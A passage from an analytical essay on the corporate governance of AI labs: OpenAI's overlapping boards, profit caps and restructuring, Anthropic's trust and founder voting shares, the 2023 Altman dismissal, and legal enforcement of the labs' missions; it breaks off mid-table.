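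This weakens the signal because a profit-driven lab expects to lose less from a structure whose overseers rarely intervene. The earlier example, with an expected loss of $40 billion against a gain of $10 billion, assumed that the overseers would always step in during a crisis. If they stepped in only one time in four, the expected loss would be $10 billion and the profit-driven lab would break even. Nobody can measure how often OpenAI's board would step in. But a lab that wanted the appearance of oversight without the cost would have good reason to fill both boards with the same people.

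The agreement reduces the conflict on safety and security questions. The company's directors may consider only the mission when deciding them, so a person on both boards has the same duty in each role. But it can be hard to decide which questions count. Directors could treat a plan to launch a model a month early as a safety question, which would bar them from considering revenue, or as a scheduling question, which would not. Directors who serve on both boards must also take annual training on their separate duties, provided jointly by the company's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers.

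OpenAI argues that the overlap between its boards avoids "fragmented governance". Directors who approve the company's budget know which safety projects have staff and which are mostly just plans. In an emergency, one group can act without first briefing and persuading a second board. Separate boards can also end up fighting each other, as the Ben & Jerry's lawsuit showed.

The argument from information is weaker than it looks, because Kolter already gets the information without a vote on the company's board. As committee chair, Kolter may attend all meetings of that board and its committees, and receives whatever the board regularly receives, plus any other safety information it is given. More Foundation directors could have the same access. A board deciding whether to release a model usually has time to consult another board, though speed matters in a security breach. Coordination is OpenAI's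 most persuasive reason, because two boards with different members would disagree more often and take longer to decide. But an outsider who relies on the Foundation to restrain the company wants some of that disagreement.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic divides control among five classes of stock. The table below draws on NDTV Profit's and Mowshowitz's accounts of its prospectus. Anthropic's Class N is a largely non-voting share for business partners and is unrelated to OpenAI's Class N.

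| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders | One per share, together 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| F | The seven co-founders, through Founder LLC | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Limited matters only | No |
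| N | Strategic partners, including Google and Amazon | None on general matters, unless the law requires it | Yes |

Much like the OpenAI Foundation's Class N shares, the trust's single Class T share keeps its power over the board however many other shares the company sells. Anthropic describes a design with five trustees who serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so here too the people at the top choose one another. But the trust is separate from the board, so its trustees can in principle remove a director without removing themselves.

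Anthropic's board had seven seats shortly before the IPO, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026). Common stockholders had elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president. Preferred stockholders had elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust had the right to fill the other four seats, which would have given it a majority, but it had filled only three, with Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan. Its directors therefore had three of the six votes. The charter then in force let the chief executive break a tie, so if the trust's directors had opposed the other three, Dario Amodei would have decided the matter.

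An Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap in 2023 that the trust could not remove the chief executive, the president or any other employee. It would have to elect directors willing to do so and then wait for them to act. Those directors don't take orders from the trustees and have responsibilities to shareholders as well as to the mission, so they might disagree with a trustee who wanted a new chief executive.

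The founders' power rests on the Class F share. Special voting shares let people with a small stake in a company have a large vote, as The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* explained. Each founder owned about 3.2% of the Class A stock after the IPO, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. A majority of Founder LLC's members decides how it casts its 50.1% of the vote, so any four of the seven can direct it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* pointed out. Four people who together own roughly 13% of the Class A stock can therefore win any general shareholder vote. Selling more shares will not change this, because the prospectus provides that neither the founders' votes nor the trust's will be diluted, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, relaying CNBC.

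General matters include elections only for the directors whom the trust does not choose. In ordinary business, the trust therefore picks most of the board and the founders pick the rest. An investor who bought every Class A share on the market could not elect a director against the founders' wishes.

The founders have more influence over the trust itself. Before the IPO, loops found nothing in the charter that let other shareholders override the trust. Converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and large majorities of several classes of stockholders. Loops concluded that any way of dismantling the trust had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. Mowshowitz reads the later prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust.

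Employees have a say through their Class E shares, which they receive almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. This is a sensible precaution, because employees who have pledged much of their stock have less to gain personally from weakening the trust than employees who plan to keep it all. But they still work for the founders, and may find it hard to vote against them in a dispute with trustees they have never met.

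Founder control will end and the Class E shares will expire when enough of the seven have left. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company from then on, but he thinks this will happen well after Anthropic itself expects AI to have transformed the world. If he is right, the trust will gain its full power after many of the decisions it was designed to influence have been made.

Outsiders can learn less about motives from the Class F share than from the trust. In a filing described in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, Anthropic justified the share by calling the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The share protects founders who care about safety from shareholders who don't, but founders who care only about money or power also want to keep control. The same article notes that the rocket company SpaceX concentrated power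 in Elon Musk when it went public, so a company can have reasons to do this without a safety mission.

### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

OpenAI has had one serious test of whether formal control survives opposition from staff and investors. On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft, the company's main investor, had no board seat and no vote on the decision. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* attributed the board's freedom to act to OpenAI's structure, which Altman had helped design and which gave directors no duty to increase shareholders' profits.

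Venture-capital investors pressed for Altman's return over the weekend, and on 20 November Microsoft announced that it would hire him to lead a new AI research group. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him there unless the directors resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it even though he had taken part in the dismissal as a director. Late on 21 November OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman to return under a new board. Most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026). D'Angelo stayed and is still a director of both the Foundation and the company.

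None of these groups had a legal right to reverse the board's decision. The employees had power because they knew how to build and run the models and could leave together. Microsoft made leaving easy by offering them jobs. It also supplied OpenAI's computing power and had a licence to much of its technology, so it could plausibly have continued the work without the nonprofit. If most of the staff had left, the directors would still have controlled the company but would have had few people to run it.

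The staff also had a financial reason to object. Investors were about to buy employees' shares in a sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale at risk. An employee with several million dollars of stock to sell could lose a great deal if the company fell apart. But the board had given staff little explanation for dismissing a popular chief executive, and many might have rebelled even without any shares. The letter therefore doesn't prove that money was the main motive, since loyalty to Altman and concern about the share price were both reasons to sign it.

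These events arguably show that the nonprofit's power was real. A handful of directors removed the head of one of the world's most valuable startups without asking its investors, which few boards of venture-backed companies could have done. The same board governed both the nonprofit and the business, so an overlap between the two roles does not always prevent intervention. In return for giving way, the directors got Altman to stay off the board at first and accept an independent review of what had happened. The review found that trust between him and the directors had broken down, and he rejoined the board after it ended.

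The opposite reading is that the directors had little real power, because they could use it only once and could not make the result last. Within days, their decision was reversed and most of them had lost their seats. TIME described their successors as better suited to a high-growth company than to a research lab worried about dangerous AI. Directors who remember 2023 may well hesitate to challenge a chief executive. If they hesitate, the reversal weakened the nonprofit's control even though its legal rights stayed the same.

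The second reading is more persuasive for a dismissal, which works only if the staff will accept a new chief executive, but it doesn't extend to everything the board can do. Halting a model's release only requires the staff to wait, and few people would give up a job and valuable stock over a two-month delay. In 2023 the board also acted without preparing the staff or making a public case based on the mission, and it might have fared better if it had done so. The 2023 board's complaint was about Altman's candour, which did not present a direct choice between safety and profit. Outsiders should conclude that the board needs the staff's consent to remove a chief executive, but they know less about its power to stop a product.

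Anthropic's customers and investors asked that same weekend whether this could happen at Anthropic. Brian Israel, the company's general counsel, told them it couldn't. But Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap she could imagine a similar crisis. Israel had a point, because the trustees cannot dismiss anyone and the founders now hold most of the general votes. But the same facts limit what the trust can do if the chief executive is the problem.

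### Money, computing power and expertise

Gad Weiss treats the weakness that OpenAI's board showed in 2023 as a general problem for these structures. He uses the term "alignment stewards" for outsiders, such as OpenAI's nonprofit directors and Anthropic's trustees, who hold formal control without a financial interest. His first objection is that whoever supplies a startup's money, computing power or expertise has informal power over it. He argues that even stewards whose interests perfectly match the public's might give in to these suppliers if the startup would otherwise fail.

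Anthropic's finances partly support the objection. Google and Amazon hold non-voting stock in the company, so the voting rules give them almost no power. But Anthropic has agreed to pay Google $111 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $31 billion for cloud computing, whether or not it uses the service. It would still owe this money if its board delayed a profitable model. However, Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, before its IPO, so an investor who threatened to withhold money would have little leverage. Using several cloud suppliers also makes it harder for any one of them to dictate terms.

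A good structure can also give the stewards resources. The agreement with the California Attorney General requires OpenAI Group to give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff, research, models and technical help it reasonably needs for its mission. The Foundation's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable, and the company can't end the arrangement without the Foundation's written consent. This partly answers Weiss, because the Foundation does not have to rely on the company's goodwill for engineers to examine a model. But those engineers could still resign, and the threat of resignations defeated the board in 2023. The nine directors who sit on both boards would also have to be willing to ask for things the company did not want to give.

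Weiss's second objection is that financially disinterested directors may be less competent to judge a model's dangers. They usually know less than the founders about how the technology works and what the staff have found, so they may miss a real hazard or block a harmless product. Such directors help when managers would release a dangerous model for profit, but they may make it more likely that a company releases one because nobody noticed the danger. Replacing knowledgeable but conflicted directors with independent ones who don't understand the models would therefore not necessarily make a lab safer.

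The best reply is that overseers need to know only enough to question the founders and recognise a poor answer. A hospital's board can refuse to open a new surgical unit even if none of its members can perform surgery. Overseers do need honest information and independent experts, so it is very important that the safety chair has the right to see everything the company's board sees about safety. Expertise is also a weak safeguard when the expert stands to gain from releasing the model, because the founders' better understanding helps the public only if they act on it.

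This reply works better for some appointments than for others. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's trust looks like a good governance body but not like an AI safety body. Of the directors it chose before the IPO, Hastings made his career at Netflix and Narasimhan made his in the drug industry. Directors with such backgrounds may be good at spotting a badly run company but still depend on its staff to tell them whether a model is deceiving its testers. OpenAI's Foundation shows that directors can have technical knowledge and be separate from the business. Kolter and Christiano are both AI researchers and neither has a vote on the company's board, but they have only two of the eleven votes on the Foundation's board.

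## Who receives the profits

People who control a lab can more easily hold back a dangerous product if they would lose little money by doing so. The division of profits therefore affects how they are likely to vote. OpenAI has divided profits in two ways, first through the capped returns of 2019 and then through the ordinary shares that replaced them in October 2025.

### How the profit cap worked

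OpenAI's first outside investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and any further return on their investment belonged to the nonprofit. As TechCrunch noted in 2019, a $10 million investment would have to generate $1 billion before the cap applied. Returns on employee equity were capped too. Only directors without a financial stake in the subsidiary could vote on payouts to investors and staff.

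According to Sacra's *OpenAI capped-profit compensation model*, a profile written for investors, OpenAI's nonprofit parent had the last claim on profits. The earliest backers and employees came first, then Microsoft, and the nonprofit would collect what remained once the others had reached their caps. If OpenAI had become only moderately successful, the nonprofit might have received nothing.

The 100-fold figure applied only to the first round. OpenAI negotiated a cap with each later investor and expected the multiples to fall as the business became less risky. By 2021 Altman described the cap as "single digits now", according to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post that takes the remark to mean the cap on new investments. Evidence from a 2026 trial, in which co-founder and early donor Elon Musk sued OpenAI for abandoning its nonprofit mission, also suggests a lower multiple. JBizNews'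 *Altman Concludes Testimony in Musk Trial, Denies Nonprofit Promises* reported that Musk's lawyers produced a January 2023 Microsoft memo projecting a return of $92 billion on investments of $13 billion. That is about seven times the investment, although the projected return may differ from the cap.

OpenAI may have loosened the caps well before it removed them. In November 2023, The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say* reported a rule change that would let the 100-fold cap rise by 20% a year from 2025. The forum post adds that The Information had reported the same change and that OpenAI had not acknowledged it. If the increases compounded, the cap would double in about four years and pass 600-fold in ten, so an investment would have to grow by more than 20% a year to reach it. OpenAI removed the caps when the change had hardly had time to take effect,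 but if the reports were right, it had weakened a promise to the public without disclosing it.

### When a cap costs anything

Suppose an investment has a 2% chance of returning 300 times the stake and otherwise returns nothing. Its expected return is 6 times the stake. A 100-fold cap would lower the expected return to 2 times the stake. A 20-fold cap would lower it to 0.4 times the stake, which is less than the investor put in, so nobody who wanted a profit would invest. If the best possible return were only 80 times the stake, the 100-fold cap would have no effect.

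What a cap reveals about its founders therefore depends on the returns they privately expect. A profit-driven founder who thinks returns will never pass 80-fold gives up nothing by offering a 100-fold cap and gains good publicity, while a founder who expects enormous returns gives up a great deal. In its 2019 announcement, OpenAI predicted it would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe its investors and staff. If its leaders believed that, the cap was a real sacrifice. But the prediction also made the promise to humanity sound more generous, so even a founder who didn't believe the prediction had reason to make it.

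A cap is also most likely to be removed when it would limit investors' profits. It costs them nothing until the company has succeeded spectacularly, and by then they have a lot to gain from removing it. If investors in the example had a 75% chance of getting rid of the cap after the good outcome, its expected cost would fall from 4 times their stake to 1 times their stake. An outsider who looked only at the written terms would overestimate the sacrifice fourfold.

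In a letter quoted in Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*, Altman justified dropping the caps in May 2025 by saying that the structure had made sense when it looked as if there might be one dominant effort to build AGI. This is a weak argument for removing the highest caps, because competition makes extreme profits less likely and so reduces what investors could expect to lose to a 100-fold cap. The argument is stronger for later investors with single-digit caps, who could reach their limits even in a competitive market.

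### Whether caps change what investors want

OpenAI hoped that caps would make investors and employees care less about profit when it conflicted with safety. Weiss doubts this for two reasons.

A cap on returns from equity doesn't limit the other benefits that some investors get. A technology company, for example, may invest in an AI startup to get early access to its models or to sell it computing power. Weiss cites a survey of 79 corporate investment funds in which only 11% gave financial returns priority over such strategic aims.

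Under its October 2025 agreement with OpenAI, Microsoft kept exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property and remained the only cloud company offering OpenAI's models through an API, as OpenAI announced. Both rights were to last until OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, according to Fortune (2025). Microsoft receives a share of OpenAI's revenue, which the two companies later agreed to limit to $38 billion in total, according to reporting by The Information cited in Reuters' *OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue sharing at $38 billion* (2026). Microsoft gave up some of its exclusivity in 2026, but it still sells more computing power when OpenAI trains bigger models.

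The caps still mattered despite these payments. The $250 billion is revenue, and if Microsoft kept a fifth of it as profit, it would earn $50 billion. Its stake in OpenAI was worth about $135 billion when the caps were removed, well above the $92 billion it had projected in 2023. So Microsoft had a large financial interest in uncapped shares as well as its strategic interests. Weiss concedes in a footnote that if pressure from investors drove the restructuring, the caps can't have been too high to matter. The objection also applies less to venture-capital funds and employees, who have few ways to profit from OpenAI except through their equity.

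Weiss's second reason is that a cap can make investors oppose safety measures that are good for the company. In Weiss's example, two shareholders each own half of a startup worth $100 million, and one of them has a cap of $50 million. The managers want to add a safety feature that has an even chance of raising the company's value to $120 million or lowering it to $90 million. On average the company gains $5 million, so the uncapped shareholder gains $2.5 million and approves. The capped shareholder gets $50 million if the feature succeeds, the same as before, and $45 million if it fails, for an average loss of $2.5 million. If both must agree, the company may not build the feature.

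The arithmetic is right, but different numbers give the opposite result. Suppose the same startup has an even chance of being worth $130 million or, after an accident, $70 million. A safety measure would prevent the accident and leave the company worth $95 million for certain, so each shareholder would get $47.5 million. The uncapped shareholder expects $50 million without the measure and opposes it. The capped shareholder expects only $42.5 million without it, because the cap limits their payout if the company is worth $130 million, and so votes for the measure.

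A cap near the expected payout makes an investor dislike all gambles, including a rushed product launch. This helps safety when the safety measure is a form of insurance, but not when it is itself a gamble. Many precautions against accidents look more like insurance, which favours the cap. Weiss's example also gives the capped shareholder a veto, whereas OpenAI's investors had no formal veto over safety. They could still pressure the board, so the objection remains, but it is the weaker of the two.

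### Shares in place of caps

The nonprofit gave up its claim to everything above the caps in return for its 26% stake and a warrant, a right to receive more shares later. It will receive those shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, which would take growth of almost 17% a year. The higher the price at that point, the more shares it gets. OpenAI calls the extra equity "significant" but gives no formula for it.

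Critics argue that the nonprofit sold its claim for far too little. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, puts the loss at more than $250 billion and cites columnist Matt Levine's estimate that the old caps would have let investors take about $272 billion in total. Levine's figure can be used to compare what the nonprofit would have received under each arrangement if the company's whole value had been paid out at once.

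| Value of the company | Nonprofit's share under the caps | Foundation's share at 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $0 | $52 billion |
| $368 billion | $96 billion | $96 billion |
| $500 billion | $228 billion | $130 billion |
| $1,000 billion | $728 billion | $260 billion |

The exchange helps the nonprofit if OpenAI ends up worth less than about $368 billion and hurts it if OpenAI ends up worth more. Investors valued the company at about $500 billion at the time. The threshold depends heavily on Levine's estimate of the total caps, which Mowshowitz considers too low and which predates some of OpenAI's fundraising. If the caps added up to $400 billion, the nonprofit would have received $100 billion from a $500 billion company and would have been better off with the shares.

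But a valuation averages good and bad futures, which strengthens the critics' case. Suppose OpenAI was equally likely to end up worthless or worth $1 trillion, which still averages to $500 billion. Under the caps, the nonprofit would have had an even chance of receiving $728 billion, or $364 billion on average, compared with $130 billion from its shares. The more OpenAI resembled a bet on a small chance of enormous profits, which is how it had described itself, the more valuable the old claim was.

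OpenAI's best defence is that the nonprofit can get money sooner. Taylor wrote that the nonprofit "now has a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". Under the caps, it might have waited many years behind other claimants, and money for AI safety research would be worth more before the dangerous systems exist than after. This is a good reason to trade away part of a distant claim, but it doesn't show that 26% was a fair price.

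It also does not explain why earlier investors needed to benefit. Some recent investors had made their money conditional on removal of the caps, but Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI could have sold them uncapped shares while keeping the caps on money it had already received. At the Musk trial, an expert witness named Schizer thought the nonprofit had been treated unfairly by its own subsidiary and Microsoft. Another expert witness, Harvard law professor John Coates, replied that some of Schizer's opinions had no quantitative analysis behind them, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. The jury did not settle the question because it found that Musk had sued too late, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

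OpenAI's account of its structure gives the Foundation's percentage only as of closing. Each sale of new shares reduces that percentage, though at recent valuations any one sale may reduce it only slightly. In December 2026 OpenAI was seeking $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Denar's *„OpenAI“ очекува годинава да потроши 45 милијарди долари*, a Macedonian news report. If the Foundation still held 26% beforehand, that sale would leave it with about 25.6%. Shares issued to employees would reduce its stake further.

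### What the Foundation has paid out

The Foundation's interest in OpenAI was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). About $140.2 billion was equity, and $26.8 billion was rights to more shares. The total has probably risen a good deal since then, given that AP put the company's value at $852 billion in spring 2026.

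The OpenAI nonprofit's grants have been tiny compared with its holdings. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that it gave away $7.6 million in 2024, including $1 million to an AI safety fund and $950,000 to the University of California, Berkeley, for research on controlling very capable AI. In 2025 it gave about $41 million, or 25 cents for every $1,000 it held at the end of the year. Nearly all of that went to 208 community organisations for work such as technology training for young people, mental health support for veterans and AI literacy, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025).

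The 2025 figure is a poor test because the Foundation received its shares only in late October. It has promised much more: $25 billion, with no deadline, for health and for "AI resilience", meaning society's ability to withstand harm from AI. In March 2026 it pledged at least $1 billion over the following year (WTOP News, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*, 2026), for purposes including life sciences, the effects of AI on jobs and mental health, and protection against biological threats. In May it announced an early commitment of $250 million for research on how to spread the economic gains from AI, according to the online digest Mentat. At $1 billion a year, the Foundation would need 25 years to fulfil its $25 billion promise.

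No law requires the OpenAI Foundation to give its money away faster. The foundation counts as a public charity, as the legal scholar Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*, so it is exempt from the rule that American private foundations must generally pay out about 5% of their investment assets each year. On holdings of $167 billion, that would come to more than $8 billion a year.

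The Foundation was also slow to hire its own staff. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified at the Musk trial that he knew of no full-time employees there before March 2026. Several of the leaders it has since appointed come from OpenAI. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, leads the Foundation's work on AI resilience, and Anna Makanju, a former OpenAI vice president, runs its civil society programme. They know the technology well, but they may be reluctant to fund research that embarrasses former colleagues.

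Generous grants would do a lot of good, but they would reveal little about whether OpenAI would sacrifice profit for safety. The shares that fund them already belong to a charity, which can't distribute them to insiders, so other shareholders lose almost nothing when it gives the money away. A profit-driven lab could support generous philanthropy by its parent and enjoy the publicity. Leaving a large part of the company with the charity does cost other shareholders money, and OpenAI probably reduced that part in 2025. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor quoted by WTOP News, says that whether OpenAI's products serve humanity is as important as where its money goes.

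### The charity's own interest in profit

A large stake gives the Foundation a reason to want OpenAI to make money. If the Foundation still holds 26%, a safety decision that lowers OpenAI's value by $50 billion would cost it $13 billion, more than 300 times what it gave away in 2025. The directors wouldn't lose this money personally, but they would have to cancel or shrink programmes they think are important.

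OpenAI regards this link as a strength. Fortune quoted Taylor as arguing that the more the company succeeds, the more the nonprofit's stake will be worth and the more the nonprofit can spend on philanthropy. The argument deserves serious attention, because $13 billion could pay for a great deal of medical research. A director who thought a new model was only slightly risky could honestly conclude that releasing it and spending the proceeds would do more good than delaying it.

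Such a judgment is difficult because it depends on guesses about rare disasters. Suppose a delay would reduce the chance of a $2 trillion accident by one percentage point. The delay would then be worth $20 billion, more than the $13 billion in lost grants. If it reduced the chance by only half a point, it would be worth $10 billion, less than the grants. Nobody can estimate such chances that precisely, so directors who want to protect the grants may lean towards the lower estimate without being dishonest.

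The agreement with California's attorney general addresses part of this problem. According to Mowshowitz's summary, the Foundation's safety committee may not consider shareholder returns, competitive pressure, market timing or financial implications. That should stop it from counting lost grants as a reason against a delay. Mowshowitz thinks perfect compliance is impossible but that the rule still helps. The company's directors have a looser rule, which lets them consider only the mission. A director could argue that $13 billion of grants would advance the mission and should therefore count in the decision.

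This conflict also existed under the old caps, which made it worse in some circumstances. Once investors had reached their caps, every additional dollar would have gone to the nonprofit, so a decision that cost a very successful OpenAI $50 billion would have cost the nonprofit the full amount. Below the caps, investors would have borne the whole loss. Ordinary shares spread the loss, so the Foundation now always has some interest in profit, and the investors always have a larger one. Anthropic's trustees don't face the same choice because their trust has no claim on profits.

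The Foundation could reduce its conflict by selling shares and investing the money elsewhere. If it sold half its stake, the same $50 billion loss would cost it $6.5 billion, and it would keep control through its Class N shares. But a charity planning to sell a lot of stock would want a high price on the day, so its directors might be most tempted to avoid bad news just before a sale.

### Personal investments in OpenAI's business partners

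Directors can also gain from OpenAI's decisions through their interests in other companies. *OpenAI Report Card* lists several such interests revealed in documents from the Musk trial. About two months after the attorney-general agreement, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo held personal stakes. Altman also had a stake of about $1.7 billion in Helion, a fusion-energy company that was negotiating to sell power to OpenAI. In total, he had more than $2 billion invested in about nine companies that did business with OpenAI. Taylor, who chairs both of OpenAI's boards, runs Sierra, an AI company that is one of OpenAI's commercial partners.

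The critics who compiled the list call this a pattern of self-dealing. The holdings alone don't prove that, since OpenAI needs chips and electricity and may have paid a fair price for them. But Weiss argues that even a fair deal can weaken a profit cap or similar restraint, because it gives the investor another way to benefit from the company's growth. An investor who owns part of an energy supplier gains when OpenAI builds more data centres, whatever happens to OpenAI's own shares.

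Taylor promised in 2024 to step aside from decisions whenever OpenAI's interests might overlap with Sierra's, according to a news report that Weiss cites. Stepping aside is a reasonable safeguard for a single contract. If Altman and D'Angelo stepped aside from a decision about Cerebras, seven of the nine directors who sit on both boards could still take part. It works less well for broad questions, such as how quickly to expand, because these affect all of OpenAI's suppliers at once and a chief executive can hardly sit out every decision about growth.

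OpenAI's 2019 rule that only directors without a stake could vote on payouts would not have covered these interests, because it applied only to stakes in OpenAI's own subsidiary. *Did OpenAI give up, or is this just a new trap?*, a May 2025 interview with Chan Loui by 80,000 Hours, recommended that the attorneys general require a majority of directors to have no direct or indirect financial interest in the business. The agreement that followed relied on the company board's own, more general test of independence. After the disclosures, a committee of the US House of Representatives opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general asked the federal securities regulator to examine Altman's dealings before OpenAI sells shares to the public.

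## Who can enforce the mission in law

A legal duty to serve the mission makes a structure less attractive to a profit-driven lab only if someone can sue the lab's directors for ignoring the mission. At OpenAI, who can sue depends on which board made the decision. Nine people sit on both boards, but the Foundation is a charity and the company is a public benefit corporation (PBC), so different parties can sue them over decisions made on each board.

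### Charity directors and PBC directors

The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the attorney-general agreement, requires the OpenAI Foundation's directors to act with loyalty and care "in support and furtherance of the Mission." They cannot defend a decision by showing that it made money for investors.

The people a charity is meant to help usually can't sue its directors. OpenAI's nonprofit is meant to help all of humanity, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the state's attorney general represents those beneficiaries under Delaware law. California's attorney general also supervises charities that do business or hold assets in the state, including those incorporated elsewhere. Either attorney general can ask a court to stop a transaction or recover misused assets. Courts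 have also traditionally let a charity's directors sue one another, and have sometimes let donors sue if they attached conditions to their gifts.

PBC directors have a looser duty, since they must balance the public benefit against profit and other interests. Under Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, they meet this duty if their decision is informed, free of conflicts of interest, and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A board would probably meet this standard even if it read its safety team's objections to a model and released the model anyway for the revenue.

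Only stockholders can sue over the balancing duty. In a private company, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the shares. In a company listed on a national stock exchange, they must together own at least 2% of the shares or shares worth at least $2 million, whichever is less.

OpenAI is still private, so shareholders need at least 2% of its stock to sue. At the $852 billion valuation given in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026), that stake is worth about $17 billion. The Foundation and Microsoft each held about 13 times the minimum when the restructuring closed. But the Foundation would be suing a board made up largely of its own directors, and Microsoft has little reason to object to OpenAI earning too much. Employees could sue together only if they pooled about $17 billion worth of shares.

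Anthropic is now listed, so stockholders need only $2 million of stock between them to sue over balancing. Two hundred people with $10,000 each could meet the minimum, and so could a small safety charity with a generous donor. But Delaware generally requires stockholders who sue on a company's behalf to have owned shares at the time of the decision they are challenging. The Long-Term Benefit Trust probably couldn't sue over balancing by itself, because it holds a single share with no claim on profits.

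An IPO would cut the minimum stake that OpenAI stockholders need to sue over the mission from $17 billion to $2 million. That would help stockholders who care about safety, but also those who think the directors care about it too much. Either group could claim that the board struck the wrong balance, and both claims would face the same test, which is lenient toward directors. Not For Private Gain (2025), a letter to the attorneys general, states that no reported case had enforced a PBC's public benefit in the decade or more since Delaware created the form.

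Stockholders who win such a case might get a court order for the board to reconsider, but probably no money from the directors personally. Delaware companies commonly excuse directors from paying damages unless they acted in bad faith or disloyally. Under the PBC law, a failure to balance interests does not count as bad faith or disloyalty if the directors had no conflict of interest, unless the company's charter says otherwise.

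Customers and the public have neither route. Under the PBC law, directors owe no duty to people merely because those people have an interest in the public benefit. In charity law, letting every beneficiary sue OpenAI would create billions of possible plaintiffs, including competitors who want to slow it down. People can still sue over their own injuries, but they could bring similar cases against a company with no social mission. In August 2025, for example, the parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to his suicide (CalMatters, *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, 2025).

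### The reversal of May 2025

The attorneys general of Delaware and California had their greatest power over OpenAI before its restructuring closed, because the company wanted assurance that they would not sue to stop it. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began a review on 9 October 2024, two months before OpenAI published its plan to end the nonprofit's control. She hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis, to examine the proposal, and worked with her California counterpart, Rob Bonta.

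Critics asked the same two officials to intervene. On 9 April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI accused the petitioners of "serious misconceptions" about the company. In the first Not For Private Gain letter, on 17 April, more than 30 signatories, including former OpenAI employees, legal experts and three Nobel laureates, asked both attorneys general to stop the restructuring. On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control.

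Jennings's office credits "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. Dorff and Whitmer (2025), in *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and its Charitable Purpose*, give some of the credit to civil society, but they had signed the letter. The letters had no legal force, and Jennings had already been reviewing the plan for six months when they arrived. The letters probably helped by supplying legal arguments and showing officials that opposition would have public support, but their separate effect is impossible to measure.

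Not For Private Gain warned in another letter later in May that the promised control might give the nonprofit little real power. Until then, the nonprofit had managed the business directly, under an operating agreement that put the mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit, so an attorney general who could sue the nonprofit's directors could challenge decisions about the models themselves. Under the new plan, the nonprofit would choose the directors of a PBC, who could lawfully put profit first. It might be able to dismiss them, but their replacements would have the same duty to balance profit against other interests. Dorff and Whitmer feared that the attorneys general would be "commanding a body that lacks the power to execute their judgment".

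The letter asked for a clause in the company's charter that put the mission above all other interests. The attorneys general obtained a clause that does this only for safety and security. In 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, an interview recorded that November, Whitmer called the loss of the nonprofit's exclusive control over AGI "poignant" but thought the concessions were a significant win compared with the original plan. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) also found the outcome much better than that plan, but still contrary to the charitable mission.

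Bonta and Jennings also used the review to raise concerns about OpenAI's products. In September 2025, after reports of deaths following long conversations with chatbots, they wrote to OpenAI that its charitable mission required it to deploy AI safely and that they would enforce this (WTOP News, *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety*, 2025). The agreement signed the following month includes a promise to keep reducing risks to teenagers.

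These events show that outsiders can enforce a charity's mission when the company needs their cooperation. Their power preserved the nonprofit's control of the board but not the profit caps. It shrank once the deal closed, because an official who objects now has to sue and prove a breach. Anthropic has no charity above it, so no attorney general could use charity law in this way to stop its stockholders from weakening the trust.

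### What OpenAI agreed to in October 2025

California's conditions are in the memorandum that OpenAI signed, and Delaware's are in a Statement of No Objection, which Jennings's office summarised when she issued it. The two sets largely overlap. The table below lists the main conditions, with durations and monitoring terms taken from the California memorandum.

| Condition | How long it lasts | Who can check |
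|---|---|---|
| The Foundation appoints the company's directors and approves major changes | While it holds Class N shares | Attorney general, through advance notice of some changes |
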